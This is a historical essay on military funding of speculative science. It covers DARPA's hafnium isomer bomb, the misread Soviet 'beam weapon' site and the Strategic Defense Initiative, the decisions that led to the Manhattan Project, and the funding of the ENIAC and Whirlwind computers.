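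DARPA had budgeted $30 million for hafnium in fiscal 2004 and 2005, and cut this roughly in half in early 2004. That March, Weinberger wrote a cover story on the project for the Washington Post's magazine. AIP's *Armed Services Committees Refuse to Authorize SIER Weapon Research* (2004) reports that by June both armed services committees had refused DARPA's request for another $4 million. The House committee cited the failed replications and was particularly skeptical of paying for production research before anyone had shown that triggering was possible. Zimmerman, who had been Weinberger's first source, thought laughter had killed the program. By that time Congress could also cite two critical reviews and two failed replications, all at least a year old.

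The Energy Department then funded a further test at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. Its organizers invited critics to comment on the plans if they agreed to accept a positive result. Zimmerman suggested mixing in runs with ordinary hafnium and having a computer conceal which was which, but the organizers rejected the idea. Khan later wrote that the experiment had been so successful that an evaluation board wanted more research. Nobody had published the data by the time Zimmerman published his account, about eight years after the affair began. Interest also continued elsewhere. Hsu, Talbert and Ward (2017), in *The Creation and Destruction of Hf-178m2 Isomer by Neutron Interaction*, proposed triggering the isomer with neutrons and looking for a chain reaction.

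### General Keegan's beam

Analysts had made the "enigma site" mistake before, on a larger scale. In May 1977 the magazine Aviation Week, drawing heavily on the views of the recently retired General Keegan, reported that the Soviet Union might soon have a charged-particle beam able to destroy the whole American missile force. Its editorial cited "hard proof" of eight successful tests and blamed the government's disbelief on the "intellectual arrogance" of elderly scientists. The Pentagon replied the same day that the possibility was remote, according to The New York Times' *Soviet Breakthrough Is Reported in Work on an Anti-Missile Beam* (1977).

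The evidence came mainly from a site near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. After the Soviet Union broke up, American visitors learned that engineers there had been testing nuclear rocket engines, which heat hydrogen in a reactor and expel it for thrust. *The Death-Beam Gap* (Pike, 1992) reviews the evidence.

| What American analysts saw | How believers in the beam explained it | What it was |
| --- | --- | --- |
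| A building 700 feet long with concrete walls 10 feet thick | A particle accelerator and its power supply | A test hall for three reactors |
| Steel spheres about 18 meters wide, in holes cut into granite | Vessels to capture energy from nuclear explosions | Tanks for liquid hydrogen |
| Rail cars carrying liquid hydrogen | Supplies for pumping out the beam tubes | Deliveries to the tanks |
| Rings of sensors around the site | Instruments for tracking the beam | Radiation monitors |
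| Large hydrogen flames | Beam tests | Rocket engine tests |

President Carter, the defense secretary and the CIA all denied there had been a breakthrough. Daniel Graham, a former head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, objected most sharply, saying that one worst-case analysis might be right but "something that depends on a whole group of them never is". If the five explanations in the middle column were independent and each had a 30% chance of being correct, the chance that all five were correct would be 0.3⁵, or about 1 in 400.

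The five were not really independent, because a real beam weapon would have made all of them more likely. A nuclear rocket would have done the same, but Pike found no sign that anyone had suggested that explanation. The United States had recently ended its own nuclear rocket program, so some of its engineers could presumably have recognized the equipment, and asking them would have taken little effort.

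In the analysts' defense, Pike notes that the Soviets had not announced a nuclear rocket program and that they scheduled their tests when American imaging satellites were not overhead. They also used one of the site's reactors to test ideas for lasers, so the suspicion of beam research was not completely wrong.

An official could also have checked the weapon itself by the method that disposed of the death ray. Earth's magnetic field bends a beam of charged particles into a curve. For electrons moving at nearly the speed of light across the field, the radius is

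radius in meters = energy in electronvolts ÷ (speed of light × magnetic field).

With an energy of 1 billion electronvolts and a field of 0.00005 teslas, the radius is

10⁹ ÷ (3 × 10⁸ × 0.00005) ≈ 67,000 meters.

Even in a vacuum, the beam would circle back before it got 140 kilometers from the accelerator. Ten times the energy would give ten times the radius, but then a 0.1% error in the energy would move the beam nearly 200 meters at a distance of 500 kilometers, and a warhead is only a few meters long. The weapon might still be possible, particularly at short range, but the Soviets would have had to do much more than build a large accelerator, and a hydrogen tank is not evidence that they had solved any of these problems.

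Reports of the beam also influenced young Russian scientists. According to an American visitor whom Pike cites, many were thrilled to be sent to Semipalatinsk in the 1980s because they expected to work on "Keegan's beam", and were disappointed to find that it did not exist.

### From the beam to Star Wars

President Reagan announced what became the Strategic Defense Initiative in March 1983, six years after the Aviation Week article. Pike connects the two through the Carter administration, which had rejected Keegan's conclusion but now had a political reason, because of the uproar, to spend more on American beam weapons. DARPA started a major effort on space-based lasers, with work on the laser itself in 1978, contracts for a targeting system in 1979 and a project on large mirrors in 1980. These projects later became part of the basis for Reagan's initiative.

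This makes Keegan partly responsible for the technology available in 1983, but much less for the decision. Reagan disliked relying on the threat of retaliation to prevent a nuclear war, and the Soviet missiles he wanted to stop were real and numerous. But he lacked evidence that a defense against them would work.

The initiative cost about $30 billion from 1984 to 1993, or around 0.06% of American GDP, so even this program fell short of the 0.1% threshold for a large commitment. It paid for research on lasers, particle beams and electromagnetic guns in orbit. *Atomic Power in Space II* (2015) explains that these weapons would need far more power than the 100-kilowatt space reactor engineers were already developing.

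In 1987 the American Physical Society published a study of directed-energy weapons by a panel with access to classified research. The panel estimated that every candidate needed at least a hundredfold improvement in power and beam quality before anyone could seriously consider it for missile defense. It thought that even in the best circumstances, an informed decision about whether such weapons could be effective would take a decade or more of intensive research. Its conclusions supported a long laboratory program but not early deployment. A review like this costs very little compared with $30 billion, and the government could have commissioned one before the program began rather than reading one four years later.

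In the early 1990s the Pentagon shifted from beam weapons to interceptors that collide with missiles. As Weinberger points out, no country had deployed a high-power laser weapon thirty years after Keegan's warning. Armed forces have since begun to use lasers against drones, but a drone a few kilometers away is a far easier target than a warhead in space.

Some of the initiative's defenders argue that it succeeded even though the technology never worked, because Soviet leaders feared it. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev took it seriously enough to make deep cuts in nuclear weapons conditional on keeping the research in laboratories, and Reagan refused. But the next year Gorbachev dropped that condition for medium-range missiles and signed a treaty to eliminate them while the American program went on. The initiative may have added to the pressure on him to negotiate,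 but its effect is hard to separate from that of the weak Soviet economy and his own wish to reduce military spending. The Soviet Union could also have answered a space defense more cheaply with decoys and additional missiles.

The argument is also a poor guide to funding, because if a weapon does not have to work, no experimental result can count against it. An agency that wants to frighten a rival should say so internally and compare the cost with that of other ways to frighten the rival.

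### What is possible and what is likely

A better defense of funding such projects is that officials can't always wait for scientists to agree. Weinberger accepts this, and thinks it was reasonable at first to look into hafnium despite some scientists' objections. She also thinks the Pentagon should take a broad view of fringe and controversial science. Zimmerman worried about becoming the next Stanford Hooper, the admiral remembered for dismissing Enrico Fermi, who brought the idea of a uranium explosive to the Navy in 1939.

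Weinberger separates the possible from the likely using a distinction that Donald Rumsfeld, the former defense secretary, made famous. In Weinberger's view, governments should prepare for the risks they know about and overprepare for those they know they don't understand. They should try to learn more about dangers nobody has yet imagined, but "you don't bet the farm on them".

Charles Herzfeld, a former director of DARPA, told an interviewer in 2007 that he expected another surprise like Sputnik. Weinberger does not dispute that one could happen, but she points out that the idea of launching a satellite was familiar long before 1957. Americans had misjudged Soviet progress on a known technology. Even the fear of a German atomic bomb, which turned out to be exaggerated, was based on a reaction that physicists in several countries had already observed. A Soviet beam or a Russian hafnium bomb,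 by contrast, would have needed the kind of secret breakthrough that Keegan's critics thought unlikely. Officials could have distinguished known technologies from those that needed such a breakthrough without secret intelligence.

For the unlikely cases, Weinberger recommends funding good scientists across a field, not necessarily those who promise the most miraculous weapons. With hafnium, this would have meant independently repeating the dental X-ray experiment and giving modest grants for general research on isomers. Carroll wanted that research to continue even after his own experiments failed to find triggering, because he thought there was still good nuclear physics to learn. A few research groups funded this way would also have been well placed to notice if anyone abroad found a way to trigger an isomer.

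## What turned nuclear fission into the Manhattan Project?

At the end of 1938, two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, found that a uranium nucleus hit by a neutron can split roughly in half. This process, fission, releases a great deal of energy and a few more neutrons, which can split further nuclei in a chain reaction. Laboratories in several countries confirmed fission within weeks, so officials who heard about it in 1939 could be confident that the effect was real, but they did not know whether anyone could turn it into a bomb that an aircraft could carry, or do so in time for the coming war.

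### A warning, a committee and $6,000

In March 1939 George Pegram, a physicist at Columbia University, telephoned the Navy Department and arranged for his colleague Enrico Fermi to speak with Navy representatives. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the government's first public account of the bomb project, reports that the Navy expressed interest and asked to be told of later work, but that nothing else came of the meeting.

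That summer Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, helped Albert Einstein write to President Roosevelt. Einstein warned that "extremely powerful bombs" were conceivable and that Germany was probably supporting the research. He thought such a bomb might be too heavy for an aircraft and have to travel by boat. Alexander Sachs, an economist and friend of Roosevelt's, took the letter to the White House on October 11. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 1999) recounts that Roosevelt was noncommittal at first and worried about finding the money, but that Sachs won him over at breakfast the next morning. *The S-1 Committee* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2017) reports that the president summed up Sachs's purpose as making sure that "the Nazis don't blow us up".

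Roosevelt then set up an Advisory Committee on Uranium under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards. It met on October 21, and on November 1 it recommended buying 4 tons of graphite and 50 tons of uranium oxide for experiments. The Army and Navy provided $6,000 the following February. By November 1940 the committee had spent about $3,200 of it.

| Date | Decision | Amount |
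| --- | --- | --- |
| February 1940 | The Army and Navy pay for the first materials | $6,000 |
| November 1940 | Columbia University receives a contract for chain-reaction experiments | $40,000 |
| July 1941 | The National Defense Research Committee approves more research | $267,000 |
| November 1941 | Total for all 16 approved projects | About $300,000 |
| December 1941 | Ernest Lawrence at Berkeley receives money for one method of separating uranium | $400,000 |
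| To the end of 1945 | Total cost of the Manhattan Project | Nearly $2 billion |

Smyth points out that by November 1941 a single radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had a budget of several million dollars. Einstein's warning, by contrast, had led to only a committee and a few university contracts, even though the president took it seriously and the feared rival was Nazi Germany.

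The main reason was that nobody yet had a bomb to propose. In 1939 Fermi saw "little likelihood of an atomic bomb." He and Szilard wanted to build a pile, a large stack of uranium and graphite that might sustain a chain reaction and produce power. A pile might one day drive a ship, but it would be much too big to drop as a bomb.

### The disappointing reviews of 1941

In June 1940 the engineer Vannevar Bush persuaded Roosevelt, in less than ten minutes, to create the National Defense Research Committee, which put scientists in charge of much of the country's weapons research. Bush headed it and took over Briggs's committee. By early 1941 Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley, was complaining that Briggs moved too slowly. Lawrence's laboratory had found a second possible explosive, plutonium, which a uranium pile could make in quantity. Bush asked the National Academy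 of Sciences for a review.

The National Academy of Sciences committee, led by the physicist Arthur Compton, reported in May. It recommended a "strong intensified effort" for six months and warned against letting an enemy use fission first. But it devoted most of its report to nuclear reactors and listed three military uses of fission. Aircraft might scatter radioactive material over enemy territory, though not before 1943. Ships might run on atomic power about three years after the first chain reaction. Bombs could "hardly be anticipated before 1945". In July the committee, which now included engineers, endorsed the first report in a second one and promised no immediate applications.

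Bush was disappointed, because he needed to know whether the work would be useful in a war the United States might soon join. Yet the date for the bomb was correct, while the British forecast that persuaded him later that summer was more than a year too early.

The reviewers' forecast was better than their physics. They were still discussing a bomb that used slow neutrons more than a year after two refugee physicists in England had worked out why such a bomb would fizzle.

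### From tons to kilograms

Otto Frisch, an Austrian, and Rudolf Peierls, a German, were physicists at the University of Birmingham. British officials classed both as enemy aliens and kept them away from radar, but let them study fission because it seemed less important. Physicists generally assumed that a bomb would need tons of uranium, if it could work at all. *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (2020) tells how Frisch asked Peierls early in 1940 what would happen with only the lighter form of uranium.

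Natural uranium is 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.7% uranium-235. Fission releases fast neutrons. In natural uranium, most of them hit uranium-238, lose speed and are eventually absorbed without splitting anything. Mixing in graphite or heavy water helps by slowing neutrons to speeds at which they readily split uranium-235, which is how a pile works.

The *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* explained why a chain reaction that relies on slow neutrons is no use for a bomb. A slow neutron takes about a ten-thousandth of a second to reach the next uranium nucleus. Once the uranium reaches a few thousand degrees, it needs only about that long to fly apart and stop the reaction. A very expensive device would therefore produce an explosion of roughly ordinary strength.

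In pure uranium-235 there is no uranium-238 to absorb the neutrons, so nothing has to slow them down. Frisch and Peierls reasoned that nearly every collision would cause a fission. By their figures a fast neutron would travel 2.6 centimeters to the next nucleus, at a billion centimeters a second, in 2.6 billionths of a second. If the number of neutrons doubles at each step, splitting every nucleus in a kilogram takes about 81 doublings, or

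81 × 2.6 × 10⁻⁹ seconds ≈ 0.2 millionths of a second.

A bomb would blow itself apart before it used all its uranium, but the chain reaction is fast enough to release a large part of the energy first.

They then calculated how much uranium-235 a bomb would need. Neutrons escape through the surface of a lump of metal, while fissions produce them throughout its volume. A larger sphere has more volume for its surface, so above a certain size, the critical size, it produces neutrons faster than it loses them. The calculation takes three steps:

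1. A nucleus presents a target to neutrons, called its cross section. Frisch and Peierls assumed 10⁻²³ square centimeters for fission. At a density of 15 grams per cubic centimeter, there are about 3.8 × 10²² nuclei in each cubic centimeter, so a neutron travels on average 1 ÷ (3.8 × 10²² × 10⁻²³) ≈ 2.6 centimeters before it causes a fission.
2. With 2.3 neutrons from each fission, Peierls's formula gave a critical radius of 0.8 times that distance, or 2.1 centimeters.
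3. A sphere of that radius weighs (4/3)π × 2.1³ × 15 ≈ 580 grams, which they gave as 600.

The correct critical mass is 46 kilograms. Most of the error came from the first step, where Frisch and Peierls used a cross section of 10 barns (a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimeters). The modern value is about 1.2 barns. Mark Chadwick (2021), in *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data*, suggests that they took the 10-barn figure from a Paris measurement of all collisions between neutrons and natural uranium, including those that do not cause fission. *Frisch's likely path to the 2.1 cm critical radius* (2026) instead says the figure was invented and was twenty times the value known in 1940.

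A cross section eight times too large makes the critical radius eight times too small, and because mass depends on the cube of the radius, the critical mass comes out more than 500 times too small. Frisch and Peierls's estimate was only 77 times too small because other mistakes partly offset this one. They ignored neutrons that bounce off nuclei without splitting them. Bouncing keeps neutrons in the metal longer and gives them more chances to cause fission. They also assumed too low a density.

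This error affected the estimate of how long the work would take, but not the more important conclusion that an aircraft could carry the critical mass, since it can carry either 600 grams or 46 kilograms. Frisch and Peierls proposed a plant of 100,000 tubes that would separate 100 grams of uranium-235 a day. At that rate, producing a critical mass would take 6 days by their figure and 460 by the correct one. Even 460 days would have been quick enough to matter in a long war, although an official given that estimate might have found the idea much easier to turn down.

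In a second, less technical memorandum, Frisch and Peierls named the critical size as the one real uncertainty and said that separating a small amount of uranium-235 would settle it. Like Einstein, they warned that Germany might be working on the same idea, but they also described a weapon of a definite size and proposed a measurement that officials could fund.

### What the MAUD committee promised

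Their department head, the Australian physicist Mark Oliphant, sent the memorandum to Henry Tizard, whose committee had backed radar five years earlier. Tizard asked the physicist George Thomson to assemble a group to study the memorandum (Reed 2025, *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*). The group became the MAUD committee, which got its name from a misread telegram about Niels Bohr's housekeeper, Maud Ray.

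One member, James Chadwick, had discovered the neutron and saw at once that 10 barns was too high. He remembered an American measurement of 3 thousandths of a barn for natural uranium, at an energy too low to split much uranium-238. Nearly all of those fissions must have come from the one nucleus in about 130 that was uranium-235, so the true value for uranium-235 would be about

0.003 × 129 ≈ 0.4 barns.

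That seemed too low to him, because the nucleus itself has a cross-sectional area of about 1.7 barns. He started new measurements at Liverpool with Frisch's help, and the committee used much better values in its final report of July 1941.

| Estimate | Critical mass of uranium-235 |
| --- | --- |
| Frisch and Peierls, March 1940 | 0.6 kg |
| MAUD committee, July 1941 | 9 kg most likely, 43 kg at worst |
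| National Academy of Sciences, November 1941 | 2 to 100 kg |
| Breit and Oppenheimer, February 1942 | 5 kg |
| Oppenheimer at Los Alamos, April 1943 | 60 kg |
| Modern value | 46 kg |

The MAUD Committee (1941) told the British government that its members had begun "with more skepticism than belief" but now thought a bomb was practical and likely to be decisive. The committee also gave specific estimates.

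| | MAUD estimate | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uranium-235 in a bomb | 25 pounds (11 kg) | About 70 kg was enough for one bomb in August 1945 |
| Explosive power | 1,800 tons of TNT | About 15,000 tons at Hiroshima |
| Cost of the separation plant | £5 million, or about $20 million | About $1.2 billion at Oak Ridge, Tennessee |
| Material for the first bomb | End of 1943 | Summer of 1945 |

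The committee's cost estimate was too low by a factor of about 60, though the comparison is a little unfair because the Americans built three kinds of separation plant and the committee had priced one. The low estimate made approval easier. The committee also admitted that nobody could test the bomb on a small scale, because less than a critical mass cannot explode. None of the usual screening methods could remove this difficulty. Scientists could only measure the cross sections, try out the separation method and trust the calculation that connected them.

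### The report in Briggs's safe

The British sent their results to Briggs and heard nothing. When Oliphant flew to the United States in the summer of 1941, he found that Briggs, whom he described as "inarticulate and unimpressive", had locked the reports in his safe without showing them to his committee.

Briggs's reasons are uncertain. Bush had tightened secrecy the year before, and a cautious official might well have locked away a secret British document. Y-12's *Events leading to the Manhattan Project* cites the difference in urgency between a country at war and a neutral one. It probably also mattered that Briggs's committee had concentrated on Fermi's pile, while the British were describing a different device that needed a different kind of factory.

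The safe probably delayed the American program less than the story suggests, because Bush and his deputy James Conant received a draft of the MAUD report from their London office in July, within days of the academy's second review. Oliphant helped by alarming people whom Bush trusted. He went to see Lawrence, who discussed the bomb with Conant and Compton in Chicago in September. Conant had previously wanted to shelve uranium research until after the war. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Moving Forward* (2014), he now said that if such a weapon was possible, the United States must build it first, and that "we can't afford not to."

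Compton and Lawrence asked for a third academy review. Bush agreed, and this time he told the committee to calculate a bomb's critical mass and destructive power instead of asking about fission in general.

Without waiting for the answer, Bush described the British findings, the likely cost and the uncertainties to Roosevelt and Vice President Henry Wallace on October 9, 1941. Roosevelt told him to move as fast as possible on research, find out what a bomb would cost, and come back for permission before building any factories. The president also promised money from a special source and restricted policy discussions to six people, including himself, Bush and Conant.

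Compton's committee reported on November 6 that a bomb would work and that separating enough uranium would cost $50 million to $100 million. Bush sent the report to Roosevelt on November 27. Roosevelt returned it on January 19, 1942, with a handwritten "OK" and advice that Bush keep it in his own safe, as the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb* recounts.

Over the next few months, the government committed to building factories. In March Bush told Roosevelt that a bomb might be ready in 1944 and that the critical mass might be smaller than expected. He was probably relying on the new estimate of 5 kilograms, which was about nine times too low. Roosevelt answered that "the whole thing should be pushed". In May Bush's advisers could not tell which of four ways of making bomb material was best, so they recommended pursuing all four as far as planning for full production.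 The Army set up the Manhattan Engineer District that August to build the plants.

### The number, the messenger, the war and the president

The British calculation was new to most of the Americans who made the decisions. Conant stopped trying to postpone the work once he had heard about a definite weapon, which suggests how much the calculation mattered. Fear of Germany cannot explain why the program grew when it did, because Roosevelt had known about the danger since October 1939 and his government spent only about $300,000 on the work in the following two years.

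But the calculation had existed since March 1940. American scientists had been in touch with the MAUD committee since that autumn, and two of them had attended some of its meetings. Compton's committee nevertheless wrote about slow neutrons in May 1941, which Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026) call "a strange oversight" in *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?*. The idea therefore needed credible advocates. Frisch and Peierls could not sit on the MAUD committee, although their memorandum had led to its creation. It took Oliphant, Thomson and James Chadwick to make the case to the Americans.

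The academy's third review was supposed to check the British conclusions, but it was only partly independent of them. Smyth calls the two reports independent because Bush did not show the MAUD report to the academy's committee. However, Oliphant had already spoken to Lawrence, a member of the committee, and the members knew what answer the British had reached. The review was still a real check on the physics, since the committee did its own calculations and arrived at a much wider range for the critical mass.

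Bush's access to the president saved time. He had been able to see Roosevelt since 1940, but he asked for a large uranium program only after reading the MAUD draft, and then got an answer in less than three months. A proposal that had to go through the Army and Navy, as the request for the first $6,000 did, would have taken longer, and someone might have stopped it.

Roosevelt decided to expand the research two months before the Japanese attacked Pearl Harbor on December 7, so the attack doesn't explain his decision. Bush's staff had also announced the reorganization just before the attack. But the war probably determined the size of the program. Lawrence's $400,000, approved eleven days after Pearl Harbor, was more than the government had approved for all uranium research up to November. In peacetime, Congress would hardly have paid to plan four kinds of factory at once before anyone knew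 whether any of them would work.

### Why Germany did not try

Between autumn 1941 and mid-1942, Germany made the opposite decision. Its army had drafted Werner Heisenberg and other physicists in September 1939 to investigate fission. In December 1941, with the war in Russia going badly, the government ordered an end to research that would not produce results during the war. The army gave up the uranium project, and in June 1942 Albert Speer, the armaments minister, concluded that a bomb was hopeless and supported only a small reactor. Popp and colleagues estimate the total wartime nuclear budget at about 10 million marks.

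Historians disagree about why Germany never made a full-scale effort to build a bomb. Gottstein (2016), in *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project*, argues that Heisenberg understood by 1941 that a bomb was possible in principle but would take many years, and that the government accepted his judgment. Gottstein worked at Heisenberg's institute for twenty years and is plainly sympathetic to him. Mark Walker, the leading historian of the German project, believes that the scientists worked as hard as they could with what they had. In his account, a new weapon seemed unnecessary while Germany was winning, and by the time it was losing, the army could support only short-term projects.

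Popp and colleagues reject this. They argue that the German bomb program didn't fail, because it never began. They find that no one in Germany worked on fast neutrons in uranium-235 or did a calculation like Frisch and Peierls's, so officials never had a basis for a decision. Heisenberg wrote half a page on an explosive in a 42-page report on reactors, but he described a reactor running out of control.

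German Army Ordnance estimated that a bomb would need 10 to 100 kilograms of explosive, according to Gottstein, which is close to the American range of November 1941. If the Germans had calculated this, differing estimates of the critical mass could not explain the different decisions. But Rose (1999), in *Heisenberg, the bomb and the historical record*, accuses Walker of relying on a remark in parentheses in a report whose main text describes an unworkable reactor-bomb weighing several tons. Reed (2025), in *Mark Walker, Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, also disputes Walker's claim that nobody in Britain or America understood bomb physics much better than Heisenberg by the summer of 1942. Reed's argument is stronger, because Speer could not have learned what to build from a number in parentheses, while the British and American reports discussed how to assemble a bomb, how powerful it would be and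 how to keep it from going off too early.

Resources explain part of the difference. Oak Ridge used nearly 1% of American electricity by the end of the war. The same amount would have been about 3% of Germany's, and Allied bombers could have reached any plant that size. Popp and colleagues conclude that Germany could not have built a uranium bomb and had only a slight chance of building a few plutonium bombs, even if it had started in mid-1940. Yet Germany did pay for the V-2 rocket, which Speer went ahead with after giving up on the bomb. The rocket cost 2 billion marks, and Popp and colleagues judge that it burdened the German economy about as much as the Manhattan Project burdened the American one.

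The expected length of the war is at least as good an explanation. German officials wanted weapons for the war they were fighting. Compton's first committee was planning for a struggle that might last "a decade or more", and the MAUD committee wrote that the work would be worthwhile even if the war ended first, because no country would want to be without such a weapon. The Germans judged the timing correctly. Even the United States, the richest country in the world, did not test its first bomb until two months after Germany surrendered in May 1945.

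Britain had the calculation, the scientists and the strongest reason to hurry, but it could not afford the factories while fighting for survival, so it sent its scientists to the American project. The Soviet Union resumed uranium research in 1942, with German armies deep inside the country. Gosling reports that the program became more active toward the end of the war, and the first Soviet test came in 1949. Japan's physicists built several cyclotrons, machines for studying nuclei, but bomb research lost its high priority as shortages grew. Physicists in all these countries knew about fission, but only the United States had both a convincing design and an economy that could pay for the plants, and it could build them out of reach of enemy bombers.

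The Americans were mistaken about the race with Germany. German physicists published about 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war, and Peierls, who read their journals for the British, saw no sign of a large program and found the results "reassuring". In March 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, director of the Los Alamos laboratory, saw a German paper that suggested the Germans were far behind, but he warned that it might be a deception. Still, the fear of a German bomb had been reasonable, because the Germans had tried to buy up Norway's heavy water and a large part of a Berlin physics institute was working on uranium.

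### What it cost

The Manhattan Project cost nearly $2 billion, about 0.3% of the roughly $655 billion that the American economy produced from 1943 to 1945. That share is three times the 0.1% threshold for a large commitment. By August 1945, about 485,000 people had worked on the project at some point, or roughly one American in 250.

Most of the money went into making the explosive. Oak Ridge cost about $1.2 billion, and the reactors and chemical plants for plutonium at Hanford, in Washington state, cost about $390 million. Los Alamos, where scientists designed and assembled the bombs, cost about $74 million by the end of 1945, less than 4% of the total.

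## How did computers and early AI win and lose military money?

In June 1943, while the Manhattan Project was building its factories, the Army signed a much smaller contract for an electronic computer. Engineers already knew that vacuum tubes, the glass switches in radio sets, could count electrical pulses, but they disagreed about whether a machine with thousands of tubes would run long enough between failures to finish a calculation.

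### ENIAC and the firing tables

The Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory in Maryland prepared firing tables, which tell gunners how to aim. Every combination of weapon and ammunition needed its own table, and a typical table took about 3,000 calculated trajectories. Someone with a desk calculator needed about 20 hours for each one, so a table represented

3,000 × 20 = 60,000 hours,

or 30 years of full-time work. A differential analyzer, a room-sized mechanical calculator, took about 15 minutes per trajectory, which still meant a month of continuous running for one table. The laboratory had one analyzer and borrowed another at the University of Pennsylvania. It ran both day and night, and the work still piled up, according to the U.S. Army Ordnance Corps' *Electronic Computers Within the Ordnance Corps* (1961).

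John Mauchly, a physicist at the university, had proposed an electronic calculator in August 1942, but both the university and the laboratory ignored him. The following spring Herman Goldstine, an Army officer and mathematician who supervised the Army's work at the university, asked Mauchly and the engineer Presper Eckert to write a new proposal. Goldstine later recalled presenting it to the laboratory's director, Leslie Simon, and Oswald Veblen, a prominent Princeton mathematician who advised the Army. By his account, Veblen listened briefly, stood up and said, "Simon, give Goldstine the money."

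The Army may also have run out of alternatives. Flamm's *Military Roots* (1988) says that engineers at National Cash Register had been developing an electronic calculator for the same laboratory until the Navy took them for codebreaking at the end of 1942.

Established experts opposed the project. Samuel Caldwell of MIT wrote that electronic equipment needed "great improvement" in reliability before anyone could trust it for computing. George Stibitz of Bell Laboratories preferred relays, the slower electromechanical switches in telephone exchanges. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann, who needed faster calculations for the atomic bomb, asked Warren Weaver, the government's head of wartime applied mathematics, which computing projects he should look at. Weaver knew about the Army's machine but did not mention it (Technics History, *The Electronic Computers, Part 4*, 2017).

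The doubts about reliability were reasonable. The machine, ENIAC, had nearly 18,000 tubes. If the average tube lasted 3,000 hours, one would fail every

3,000 ÷ 18,000 hours = 10 minutes.

To limit tube failures, Eckert's team ran components well below their rated voltage and power, built everything from a few simple circuits, and represented numbers by whether a pulse was present, so that a weakening tube did not gradually change the answer. ENIAC lost a tube every day or two, according to the Computer History Museum, and its maintenance crew learned to fix a fault in 15 minutes. One failure every 36 hours among 18,000 tubes works out to an average tube life of about 74 years. Even so, ENIAC ran without trouble for only about 100 hours a week, and tubes caused 90% of the interruptions.

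The Army paid for ENIAC in stages. The first contract committed $61,700 for six months of research and a report. Nine supplements raised the total to $486,804.22, nearly eight times the original amount. Paul Gillon, the officer responsible, kept the design from growing. When a promising new kind of memory appeared, he insisted on proven circuits for ENIAC and ordered a second machine to try out the new memory.

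ENIAC came too late for the war. Its first job, late in 1945, was a calculation for the hydrogen bomb, and the university dedicated it in February 1946. The Army had paid for the machine because it needed firing tables, but ENIAC could do other calculations quickly too, so it was still valuable after the war.

### Whirlwind, a computer without a job

Whirlwind also began with a definite purpose, but lost it. In 1944 the Navy asked MIT for a flight simulator that could imitate any aircraft, and soon approved $875,000 for the project. Jay Forrester, the young engineer in charge, needed a machine that worked in real time, responding to a pilot's controls as fast as an aircraft would. After learning about ENIAC, he decided to build a digital computer. The computer soon became the whole project, and nobody built the simulator.

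According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), Forrester estimated in 1946 that the Whirlwind computer alone would cost $1.9 million, and in 1947 he raised the estimate to almost $3 million. By 1949 Whirlwind was taking nearly 65% of the money the Office of Naval Research spent on mathematics. *Project Whirlwind* (Redmond and Smith, 1975) lists the estimated costs of its competitors.

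| Computer | Estimated cost |
| --- | --- |
| Whirlwind, MIT | $3 million, or $3.75 million with earlier research |
| Mark III, Harvard | $695,000 |
| Von Neumann's computer, Princeton | $650,000 |
| Hurricane, Raytheon | $460,000 |
| UNIVAC, Eckert and Mauchly's company | $400,000 to $500,000 |
| CALDIC, University of California | $95,000 |

Forrester said the comparison with Princeton was unfair because it was building a single experimental machine, while MIT was building the prototype for a whole line. He wanted very high speed and reliability, and built in extra equipment to find faults. The Navy's program managers were mostly mathematicians and could not easily tell whether this was good engineering or extravagance. One Navy scientist complained in December 1949 that Raytheon had done much more for less money. Within a year, another Navy official recommended canceling Raytheon's contract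 because the company could not meet its schedule or budget.

The Navy tried to get an independent opinion. In the spring of 1949 Harry Nyquist, a leading engineer from Bell Laboratories, visited MIT with three Navy officials, and they were impressed by the engineering. That December a Defense Department panel of three, again including Nyquist, reported on all the military's computer projects. It praised Whirlwind's staff but said the machine lacked a "suitable end use" and that the Navy should stop paying to finish it if none could be found. The two reviews are compatible because the first was mainly about whether Whirlwind would work and the second about whether anyone needed it.

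Forrester's *Discussion of the Comments on Project Whirlwind* (1950) calls the panel's treatment of the project "extremely unfavorable". He had some grounds for complaint, because the panel criticized the military for doing too little work on real-time computing but did not connect this with Whirlwind, the most advanced real-time computer in the country. Forrester had proposed using it for air traffic control, antisubmarine warfare and air defense. But these were ideas for studies, and no military command had asked for any of them and offered to pay.

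### The Soviet bomb and SAGE

In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb, several years earlier than Americans had expected, and the Air Force began to worry about bombers coming over the North Pole. It set up a committee under George Valley, a physicist at MIT, to study the country's air defenses. Valley's committee compared them to an animal that was "lame, purblind, and idiot-like", and considered idiocy the worst of the three.

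The committee called the system idiotic because of the way it handled information. Each area had its own radars, and people plotted aircraft by hand and passed reports to one another by voice. A jet bomber flying at 600 miles an hour covers 10 miles in each minute this takes. Adding radars to close gaps at low altitude would have given the overloaded control centers even more to plot. A computer could relieve them by combining the reports, but only if it worked in real time.

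On the morning of March 6, 1950, MIT's leaders and the Navy agreed to hold Whirlwind's budget for the next year to $250,000, though Forrester had asked for $1.15 million. That afternoon Valley proposed using Whirlwind for air defense experiments and said the Air Force would probably contribute $500,000. The Korean War broke out in June and made air defense more urgent, but most of the money did not arrive until November. By then the Defense Department panel had revised its report and now thought Whirlwind's objective was important enough to justify the expense.

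The Navy eventually spent about $3.6 million on Whirlwind and the Air Force $13.8 million. By 1953, the engineers had replaced the computer's unreliable memory tubes with a new memory made of tiny magnetic rings. This design became the standard computer memory and remained so until the early 1970s. MIT earned $25 million in royalties from it, more than the $17.4 million the two services had spent on the project.

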